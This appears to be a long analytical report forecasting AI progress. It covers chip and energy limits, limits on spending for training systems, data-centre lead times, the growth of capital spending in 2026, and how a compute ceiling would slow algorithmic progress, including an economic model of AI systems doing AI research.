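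Constantin's most pessimistic calculation has already proved wrong. She assumed that memory would keep improving at its historical rate of 30x in 20 years, and that developers would accept at most a doubling of the time spent moving data. Under those assumptions, training compute could grow only 3x by 2030 and 17x by 2040. It grew 5x a year, passing the 2030 figure within a year. The calculation probably failed because each added chip brings its own memory, and because high-bandwidth memory improved faster than the older kind. Constantin herself pointed out that better memory and software could loosen the limit.

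The blogger Veedrac argued in 2021 that chips still had ample room to improve. Veedrac noted that people had been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades, but transistor density had kept rising. The industry's roadmap at the time implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, 20 times the density of Nvidia's chips. Stacking layers of transistors would allow much more. A hundred layers, each 40 micrometres thick and 30 millimetres on each side, would hold about 100 trillion transistors, over a thousand times as many as an H100. Epoch AI summarises Veedrac's range for further improvement as 20x to 100x, depending on how well stacking works.

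Heat is the main problem with the larger figures. At the H100's power per transistor, the hundred-layer block would draw almost 900 kilowatts in a space smaller than a matchbox. Most of the block could be memory, which uses less power, but stacking doesn't reduce the energy each operation uses, so the CMOS energy limit would still apply.

In late 2025, Veedrac checked the forecast against what had happened. The densest chips were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020, although the M1 was ahead of the trend. The next generation of manufacturing was expected to increase the density of on-chip memory by slightly less than 20%, and Veedrac admitted having underestimated this obstacle. The roadmap had delayed one of its targets for wire spacing from 2028 to 2033, partly because better packaging had made finer wires less urgent. There had been little news of most of the new memory technologies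 that had looked promising in 2021.

Yet AI chips had improved so quickly that Veedrac couldn't tell how much of the gain had come from denser transistors. On the evidence so far, Constantin was closer to right about transistors and Veedrac about performance. Both results make sense if designers have been using up one-time gains.

Energy efficiency has also been improving more slowly than its long-run rate of 55% a year. The H100 does 1.4×10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The B300 should do about 2.0×10¹², assuming its 16-bit speed is about half its 8-bit speed. That is a gain of about 13% a year over three years. Buyers of the B300 gain much more only if they can use 4-bit arithmetic.

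### Headroom

At past rates of improvement, the limits are roughly one to three decades away from their starting points.

| Limit | Improvement left | Counted from | Growth a year | Headroom in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor size and number of cores | 3x to 30x | 2020 | Model's own forecast | 7 to 15 |
| Transistor density, one layer | 20x | 2021 | 1.41x | 9 |
| Transistor density with stacking | 100x | 2021 | 1.41x | 13 |
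| Energy efficiency of CMOS | 207x | 2022 | 1.55x | 12 |
| Computation per dollar, free CMOS chips | 2,300x | 2023 | 1.49x | 19 |
| Landauer's limit | 3,000,000x | 2025 | 1.55x | 34 |

The rows measure different things, and only computation per dollar corresponds directly to H. A practical range of 10x to 2,000x seems reasonable for H within ordinary silicon. The low end assumes that transistors soon stop shrinking and designers get one more round of gains from packaging and specialised circuits. The high end requires chips to become far more efficient and almost free.

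If efficiency kept growing at its recent rate of 13% a year, CMOS would take much longer to reach its limit, about 40 more years. The extra time would come only from chips improving more slowly, so computation would also get cheaper more slowly.

A slowdown in chip improvement can also delay AI more than a ceiling would. In the earlier example with a tenfold limit on spending, a tenfold limit on chip improvement added 0.4 years. If price-performance instead had no limit but grew only 13% a year, the target would be reached 1.4 years later.

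## How far and how fast can spending on AI hardware grow?

M, the limit on spending, usually affects the date of a capability more than H does. It is also harder to estimate, because no physical law sets it. Forecasters have mostly picked the most they thought anyone would spend and counted the years until the spending trend reached it. At least two did this before the current boom.

### Earlier forecasts of the limit

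In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) estimated how long spending could sustain this growth. The price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so nearly all of the growth had to come from bigger budgets. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that had used the most compute, cost roughly $10 million. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. He assumed that the US government could spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years,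 so he concluded that the trend could last ten years at most.

Four years later, in *AI and Compute* (2022), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) extrapolated nearly the same trend and projected that a single model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, because by December 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year. CSET identified the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors as a third obstacle, and suspected that the slowdown had already begun.

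Both forecasts were right that tenfold growth couldn't last, but it ended long before the money would have run out. If it had continued for five years after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of late 2022 would have used about 2×10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, used about a thousandth of that. Epoch AI puts the cost of the largest run of 2023 at $61 million, which is 0.3% of Carey's limit for a company. Carey had called his figures upper bounds and warned that growth might end earlier if AI research turned out to be less useful commercially. The early growth was probably partly catching up, as laboratories went from a few chips to thousands, after which each further increase needed a business case.

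Neither forecast anticipated how long a slower trend could continue. CSET expected progress to depend more on efficiency and narrower applications than on much larger amounts of compute, but training compute rose about 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Chatbots and coding tools had begun to earn money, and the budgets that companies considered affordable rose with that revenue. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. That is more than Carey thought the US government could find, although it covers far more than one experiment.

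### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) made a newer version of the argument that starts from the computers used for training. He compared the systems that trained frontier models two years apart and extended the trend to 2028.

| Year | Chips | Speed in FLOP per second | Cost | Compute of one run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s | 7×10¹⁸ | Not given | 2×10²⁵ |
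| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100s | 1×10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3×10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwells | 1.1×10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4×10²⁷ |
| 2028 | On trend | 1.5×10²² | $140 billion | 5×10²⁸ |

The 2026 row describes a site in Abilene, Texas, that the builder Crusoe was preparing for OpenAI. From 2022 to 2026, speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Epoch AI's growth rate of 5x a year is higher mainly because it also counts the increase in run length, while Nesov assumes that every run lasts about 3.5 months. Multiplying 3.55 by the 1.4x yearly growth in run length gives 5.0.

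The costs cover everything, including networks and buildings. Nesov puts an installed H100 at about $45,000 and an installed Blackwell, which is 2.5 times as fast, at about $55,000. Price-performance therefore improves 1.42x a year, close to the rate Epoch AI had estimated for chips in general, and the cost of the whole system grows 2.35x a year. A system on this trend would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks nobody will pay the 2030 price unless AI has become far more useful by then.

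If spending stops growing at $140 billion, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, and its growth falls from 3.55x a year to 1.4x. Between 2022 and 2028, training systems become about 2,000 times as fast. At 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold increase takes 22 to 23 years, until around 2050.

#### Objections and replies

Several readers thought 2050 was too late. One objection is that Nvidia sells its chips for much more than they cost to make, so the same $140 billion would buy a faster system if competition removed the margin. Nesov calculated that even if margin made up 90% of a server's price, removing it would make the whole system only 62% cheaper. That would save 2.8 of the 22.5 years. He later estimated Nvidia's margin at about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, in which case the saving is less than a year. Removing the margin would also help only once. If margins fall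 soon, the extra compute arrives before 2029 and the slowdown afterwards is steeper.

Another reader counted chips instead of dollars. The compute of the largest run depends on chip speed per square millimetre, the area of chips that factories produce, the share of that area used in the run, and the length of the run. For the next three years, the reader expected speed to grow 1.35x a year, area 1.65x and share 1.5x, with run length constant, for a total of about 3.3x a year. That is close to Nesov's 3.55x. Part of this growth can't continue, because the share of the world's chips in one run can't keep rising. AI also used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, so output for AI could grow quickly by displacing other products, but only until the factories were full. After that, the reader expected output to grow 1.3x a year and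 chip speed 1.2x, or 1.56x together. At that rate, the second 2,000x takes 17 years and ends in 2045.

Nesov then revised his assumption about money and reached almost the same figure. The largest building projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 prices, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI companies follow the same pattern, a training system in 2050 could cost $840 billion. Spending would grow about 1.1x a year and compute about 1.55x. But Nesov thought that a slowdown around 2030 would bankrupt many AI companies, and that investment would then recover from a lower level.

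By contrast, one reader objected that chip sales pay for the research that improves chips, so chip improvement might drop to almost nothing if spending levels off. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse. He uses 1.4x because price-performance has followed that trend for decades, even though nobody could say in advance what would sustain it. The two-limit equation treats M and H as independent, but if the reader is right, reaching M would also lower h.

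Nesov's calculation assumes that AI doesn't become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, though he says he doesn't particularly expect this assumption to hold. He bases his budget for 2028 on what the existing technology giants earn. A product that is mildly useful to everyone on earth brings in roughly $100 billion a year, which could pay for a $200 billion project every two years. Of that $200 billion, $140 billion would go to computing hardware and $60 billion to power supply, buildings and other infrastructure.

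### Lead times

Even a developer with unlimited funds has to wait for chips, buildings and power. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI argues that the wait gets longer as projects grow, and that this slows spending before money runs out.

An economic model called GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI itself calls dubious. Investors hold back because they can't know whether they will get their money back. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to fund growth in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the revenue from each stage before funding the next. The length of a stage depends on the lead time, which is the time between planning a project and putting the resulting model to use.

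| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

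A developer can reserve hundreds of rented chips within days, and a thousand running for two months are enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Buying tens of thousands takes longer. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s. For a hundred thousand or more, a developer usually needs a new building. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but most projects of that size take one to two years. Sites that draw more than a gigawatt take longer still. Crusoe planned to have 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene two years after breaking ground, and Meta's Hyperion site is planned for late 2029 or 2030, which would make it a four- to five-year project. Spending more than $30 billion requires more chips than existing factories can make. Upgrading a factory requires machines that the Dutch company ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus the time to get permits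 and reach full production quality.

Investment rises by four orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom, and the lead time rises by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Most of the evidence for such a steep rise is in the last row. Up to $30 billion, each tenfold increase adds eight to ten months. Epoch AI also uses eight months in its closing remarks and calls four months plausible.

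OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. If each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times, the date moves to around 2035. Five yearly steps of 2.2x bring the stock close to $800 billion. Each step is about a third of an order of magnitude, so it takes four months longer than the one before it. The five steps therefore take an extra 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, which add up to five years. This total is more than the increase in the lead time itself, which is less than two years for the 67-fold growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion, because each step's extra wait adds to the earlier ones. If each tenfold increase added four months instead of a year, the total delay would be 20 months.

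This sum assumes that a developer finishes one step before ordering the next. If it orders the second data centre while the first is still being built, the waits overlap and only the last one adds to the delay. The delay is then also about 20 months, and the trillion-dollar stock arrives around 2032.

Lead times limit a developer's total compute before they limit its largest training run, because the developer can give training a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that doing so could keep training compute growing 5x a year for one or two more years. A developer that now spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could raise that share fivefold, to half. That is enough for two years of 5x growth if total compute still grows 2.2x a year. After that, final runs can grow only as fast as total compute.

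### Spending and supply in late 2026

Spending has grown faster since 2025 than either argument implies. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times their 2024 total. These figures include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

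All the forecasts for 2027 show further growth. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives figures from the market researcher TrendForce for nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese. Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* reports worldwide estimates by the research firm Gartner. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports a forecast by the credit-rating agency Moody's for six American companies.

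| Forecaster and coverage | 2026, in billions | 2027, in billions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, six US companies | Over $800 | Over $1,000 | Not given |
| TrendForce, nine cloud companies | $957 | Over $1,500 | 60% |
| Gartner, all AI infrastructure | $1,563 | $2,397 | 53% |
| Gartner, AI servers only | $528 | $957 | 81% |

Spending $140 billion on one training system in 2028 no longer looks extreme next to these sums, as it's less than a tenth of what TrendForce expects nine companies to spend in 2027. SpaceX, which is expanding the Colossus data centres, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. A plan of that size may well slip, but in 2025 Nesov assumed that a large technology company could afford at most $80 billion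 a year.

However, the nine companies' total spending is growing only 1.5x to 1.8x a year, while the cost of Nesov's training systems is growing 2.35x. The largest systems can outgrow the total for a while by taking a bigger share of it, because a $25 billion system is less than 3% of TrendForce's figure for 2026. If the total levelled off at $1.5 trillion a year, a $770 billion system would take about half of the companies' spending for a year. If the total instead kept growing 60% a year, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of US GDP.

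#### Money

The companies can no longer pay for this growth out of their own earnings. Free cash flow, the money a company has left after running costs and investment, totaled $62 billion over the past twelve months for the four largest spenders, according to Fitzgerald. That was down 70% in a year, and it was negative in the third quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. Moody's says its six companies generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June, less than the $800 billion they are about to spend. They are borrowing the difference or raising it from shareholders. Moody's thinks most of them can take on more debt but warns that higher financing costs could eventually restrain spending.

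Investors have started to object to this spending. According to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day at the end of October after reporting slower growth in advertising. The fall came even though its cloud sales had more than doubled. None of the four companies responded by announcing lower spending for 2027, and three said theirs would rise substantially. Cotra's spending forecast assumed that technology companies could borrow heavily against their market value, and they are starting to test how much lenders will provide.

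#### Chips, memory and power

Suppliers are also struggling to keep up. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside companies delivered data-centre capacity late. Key4biz reports, citing the Moody's study, that producers have already sold almost all the memory for AI systems they will make in 2027 and 2028. Getting a new connection to the electricity grid takes years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, so some American developers are building their own power plants. Moody's expects construction in the United States to be slower and more expensive than planned.

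Shortages also raise prices. Gartner attributes part of the 81% growth in server spending to more expensive memory, so the added spending will buy less compute than it would at stable memory prices. CSET warned in 2022 that prices might rise when demand outran supply. The two-limit equation treats money and chips as separate limits, but a shortage also links them, because extra spending partly raises prices and so lowers price-performance.

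These delays support the basic point of the lead-time argument. But companies are ordering several stages at once, whereas the argument assumes that investors wait for results from one stage before paying for the next. Google has signed $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its capital spending for 2026, and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations. The five largest American cloud companies together have commitments of $2.8 trillion, including about $1 trillion of leases on data centres that haven't opened. A shift of about two years therefore fits their behaviour in 2026 better than a shift of five, though they could go back to waiting for results if lenders become more cautious.

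OpenAI's growth supports the same conclusion. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates that the company's chips draw about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and 3 to 4 gigawatts a year later, and might reach 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Fivefold growth in two years is 2.2x a year, the same rate that Epoch AI thought lead times would slow. Nesov estimated these numbers from contracts and interviews, and the 10 gigawatts of capacity doesn't exist yet. If OpenAI reached 10 gigawatts a year later, its growth rate would fall to 1.7x a year.

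### A plausible range for the spending limit

The largest training runs have fallen behind the trend even though total spending is ahead of it. In a 2025 post, Nesov projected runs of 4×10²⁷ FLOP for 2026 and 5×10²⁸ for 2028. In 2026, he lowered these projections to 1.3×10²⁷ and 2×10²⁸. Even in 2025, he doubted that anyone would complete a 5-gigawatt site for a single developer by 2028, and thought 2 gigawatts more likely. A large budget doesn't automatically produce a large training system, because companies spread their chips over many sites and uses.

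For 2031, however, he now expects 2.2×10²⁹ FLOP. Three years of growth at 1.4x a year from the old 2028 figure would have given 1.4×10²⁹. In the new projection, training compute grows 3.9x a year until 2028 and 2.2x a year from 2028 to 2031. He still expects growth to slow at about the same time, but much less sharply in the first years.

A 2-gigawatt system would cost about $100 billion at Nesov's $50 billion per gigawatt, four times the cost of the 2026 system. The $770 billion system that he ruled out without a commercial breakthrough would cost about 30 times as much as the 2026 system. A reasonable range for M, the spending limit for a single training system, is therefore 4x to 30x, and the tenfold limit in the earlier examples is near the middle. If spending grows 2.35x a year, it would reach the limit in 1.6 to 4 years, between 2028 and 2030. Longer training runs could extend this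 period a little, because going from 3.5 months to nine would provide 2.6 times as much compute without any new chips.

The upper end is much less certain than the lower, because the limit depends on what AI earns. Nesov notes that people worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year from work. If AI companies captured 1% of that, they could invest hundreds of billions a year, and a $770 billion system would become an ordinary, if very large, business decision. The spending limit is most likely to hold where AI remains too weak to replace much paid work. If AI is already close to the target capability, it will probably earn enough to raise the limit, and a forecast that combines a near target with a low fixed M will overestimate the delay.

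## Does a hardware ceiling also slow algorithmic progress?

Once compute stops growing, the remaining progress has to come from better algorithms. The constant-rate formula assumes that algorithms would still improve 3x a year. If that rate halved, measured in orders of magnitude per year, developers at the ceiling would need twice as long to reach the same target. The delay therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve now and whether they would keep improving at that rate on a fixed stock of chips.

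### How fast algorithms improve now

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of 230 models. It predicts each model's performance from its size, training data and release date, and attributes the improvement associated with later release dates to better algorithms. By this measure, algorithmic progress made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

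Two newer estimates get similar numbers from different data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year. Keeping only open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices leaves an algorithmic gain of about 3x a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. It compares models of different sizes that share the same algorithms, and finds that ten times more training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8x. Horizons have grown faster than the growth in compute can explain at that rate, and an algorithmic gain of 3.5x a year would account for the difference (95% confidence interval roughly 2x to 37x).

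*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which also falls in this range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, while Whitfill and colleagues include the later stages. The price data concern finished models.

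Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, put the rate at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. In February 2026, its co-author Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10x for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each capability level. A weighted average of these trends gives 60x a year, and other ways of combining them give as little as 16x.

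With the 100x ceiling in the worked example, developers use 37 times less compute than they otherwise would have. The last column of the table shows how long algorithms would take to make up the difference if they kept improving at a constant rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year | Years to make up 37x |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3x | 3.3 |
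| Whitfill and colleagues | All training, from time horizons | 3.5x | 2.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores | 6x | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10x | 1.6 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16x to 60x | 0.9 to 1.3 |

Ho thinks the main reason for the spread is a shortage of good data. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so some trend lines pass through only a few models and occasionally imply absurd rates, such as 30,000x a year. The 2024 study, which Ho also worked on, assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. He accepts that dropping this assumption could make the estimated progress up to nine times slower. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress, though he thinks only slightly.

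MIRI's rate is the wrong one for a ceiling because developers who are catching up can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If everyone is at the same ceiling, the leaders have no larger model to learn from. A rate between 3x and 10x seems more plausible for the leaders, though the evidence is poor.

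### The idea-production law

All of these rates come from years in which compute was growing. To estimate what happens when it stops, Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research, in which effort produces ideas and ideas may get harder to find. Applied to AI, it says

dA/dt = k A^(1−b) E^q.

A is the algorithmic level, the factor by which better algorithms multiply training compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is experiment compute, and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and q is the return to experiment compute. If q is 0.4, ten times as much experiment compute makes progress 2.5 times as fast.

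Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

g = k E^q / A^b.

If E grows at a steady rate e, the numerator grows at qe and the denominator at bg. Whenever g is too high, the denominator grows faster and pulls it down, and whenever g is too low, the reverse happens. Growth settles at the point where the two are equal:

g = (q/b) e.

So steady growth in experiment compute leads to steady growth in algorithms.

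With E frozen, the numerator stays constant while A keeps rising, and every improvement slows the next one. After t years the growth rate is

g(t) = g / (1 + bgt),

where g on the right is the growth rate at the moment of the freeze. Over the same period A rises by a factor of (1 + bgt)^(1/b).

These are continuous growth rates, so 3x a year corresponds to a g of ln 3, or 1.10. If b is 0.4, growth slows from 3x to 1.7x a year within 2.3 years. A tenfold gain takes 3.4 years instead of 2.1, and a hundredfold gain takes 12 instead of 4.2. Progress never stops, but each further tenfold gain takes about two and a half times as long as the one before.

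In the worked example, algorithms had to supply a further 430-fold gain after compute stopped growing, which took 5.5 years at a constant rate of progress. If experiment compute freezes at the same time as training compute, the same gain takes 23.5 years, and the delay rises from 3.3 to 21 years.

The law applies only if the ceiling covers experiments. Under a legal limit on the size of a single training run, E can keep growing and the constant-rate formula remains a fair approximation.

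### The return to experiment compute

The value of 0.4 for q comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group used interviews and surveys to estimate that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, and the base-ten logarithm of 2.5 is about 0.4. This estimate is a judgement about a hypothetical increase, and nobody has measured the effect by giving research teams different amounts of compute.

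Company spending gives a rough check on the survey value. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a company that spends its research budget efficiently will divide it in proportion to the return on each input. One estimate they cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training models, which would leave about two thirds for compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite the reverse for OpenAI, with 67% for labour and 33% for compute. The survey value lies between these two estimates, near the lower end.

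The steady-growth equation then gives b = qe/g. If experiment compute and algorithms have both been improving about 3x a year, b equals q. If algorithms have instead been improving 10x a year on the same growth in experiment compute, b is only 0.19, because the difficulty of finding new ideas must be rising more slowly. A tenfold gain then takes 1.3 years on frozen compute, compared with 1 year if compute kept growing, and a hundredfold gain takes 3.2 years instead of 2. Higher estimates of algorithmic progress therefore reduce the effect of a ceiling, both because progress starts out faster and because it slows less for each gain.

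If algorithms have been improving 10x a year rather than 3x, past models are further apart in effective compute. Future capabilities may be too, so reaching them may take more effective compute than the 3x rate implies.

#### Researchers

The law leaves out the number of researchers, so it overstates the importance of compute. Suppose research effort scales with experiment compute to the power 0.4 and the number of researchers to the power 0.6, and both have been tripling every year. Effort has then also been tripling every year, so b must be 1 to produce 3x annual growth in algorithms.

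If compute freezes now and companies keep tripling their research staff, algorithmic progress slows towards 1.9x a year and stays there. A tenfold gain takes 2.8 years and a hundredfold gain takes 6.2 years. Both take about half as long as in the version without researchers. The delay in the worked example falls from 21 years to about 6.

Companies can't triple their staff for long, though. Whitfill and colleagues use staff growth of 1.6x a year for OpenAI, and at that rate algorithms would eventually improve only 1.3x a year. If hiring froze along with compute, a tenfold gain would take more than eight years. If the ceiling were a physical limit on chips, companies could still spend more on researchers, but a collapse in investment would probably stop both compute growth and hiring.

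### Gains that depend on scale

This report has so far assumed that a better algorithm multiplies effective training compute by the same factor for training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing transformers, the architecture that became dominant in language modelling after 2017, with LSTMs, an older kind of network.

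The researchers first removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The complete modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times. They then trained both architectures at several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one. The features that developers had added since 2017 gave about the same advantage at every size.

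Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their estimates to 1.3×10²² FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they included by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360x. The first two changes, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

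If compute had frozen in 2017, developers would still have had the transformer, but its advantage would have stopped growing. The improvements that don't depend on scale would have added at most 2.6x over the next six years, or 1.2x a year. Better data and ways of splitting text into pieces might have raised the rate to 1.5x a year, based on the upper figures that Gundlach and colleagues quote from other studies. At those rates, the 430-fold gain in the worked example would take 14 to 38 years, unless someone discovered another architecture as good as the transformer.

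A ceiling may also make such discoveries harder. An improvement that helps large models can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers may discard it. The rule that Chinchilla replaced was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models.

#### Objections to the scaling evidence

Cunningham and colleagues say this evidence conclusively shows that algorithms don't act as a fixed multiplier. Epoch AI is more cautious, because the LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times larger. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes only a 7x gain to the transformer, or about 20% of nine years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues quote 60x from the same work, but even that would be only about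 40% of the 22,000-fold total, compared with 72% in their own reconstruction.

Data is another reason for doubt. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho notes that capabilities improved during the year before his article without much growth in training compute, and he attributes the gains more to better data than to scale. Some of that progress could continue under a ceiling, because developers can filter text more carefully or pay experts to write problems without training larger models. Generating synthetic data, however, uses the same scarce chips.

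A third objection is that developers look for algorithms that suit the compute they expect to have. While training runs grow 5x a year, they have little reason to search for algorithms that work best for runs of a fixed size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a permanent limit might redirect their work and find such algorithms. If so, past progress depended on scale because of what developers chose to look for, and a ceiling would add fewer years to timelines than the 2017 comparison implies.

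### What innovations cost to discover

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments. The transformer experiments took 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H800 chip could do in about a day and a half. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any FLOP because they produce identical results more efficiently, although testing some of them took many chips at once.

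Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half of the innovations used no more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half of them. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Both this and what Gundlach and colleagues report can be true, although they seem to conflict. The transformer took little compute to discover, and most of its benefit came later, in runs hundreds of times larger than the original experiments. Under a ceiling, researchers would keep making discoveries like this, but they would gain less from each one because they couldn't follow it with ever larger runs.

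Barnett's count probably understates the compute that research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether an idea still helps at scale. It also gives a small adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so losing half of the innovations could reduce progress by much more or much less than half.

The compute used per innovation has also been rising 2.5x a year, compared with about 1.3x for computation per dollar. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Ideas may be getting harder to find, as the law assumes, or researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it. Barnett himself expects researchers with less compute to run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. A ceiling above today's level would leave them plenty of compute for such experiments.

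### AI systems as researchers

All of this assumes that people do the research. If AI systems did it instead, research labour could grow enormously without any hiring, and progress would depend on how much that labour could achieve with a fixed number of experiments.

Tom Davidson takes this up in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress in which AI improves its own algorithms without more hardware. Davidson starts from a formula that economists use for production with two inputs, here compute K and research labour L:

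Y = [0.5 K^ρ + 0.5 L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, and ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is negative, labour can't fully make up for missing compute, and progress has a maximum speed no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are.

| ρ | Maximum speed relative to today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.5 | 4x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
| −0.1 | 1,024x |
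| 0 | No limit |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. With the estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing, progress could become at most about six times as fast. Davidson thinks these estimates are too pessimistic for AI research because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, and because they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. He also argues that researchers with unlimited time could design better experiments, stop the bad ones early and optimise every piece of software. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible and puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

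Davidson's most interesting argument is that a fixed stock of chips doesn't mean a fixed number of experiments, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer of those now than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. A ceiling would help his case a little, since large experiments would stop needing more compute once the largest runs stopped growing.

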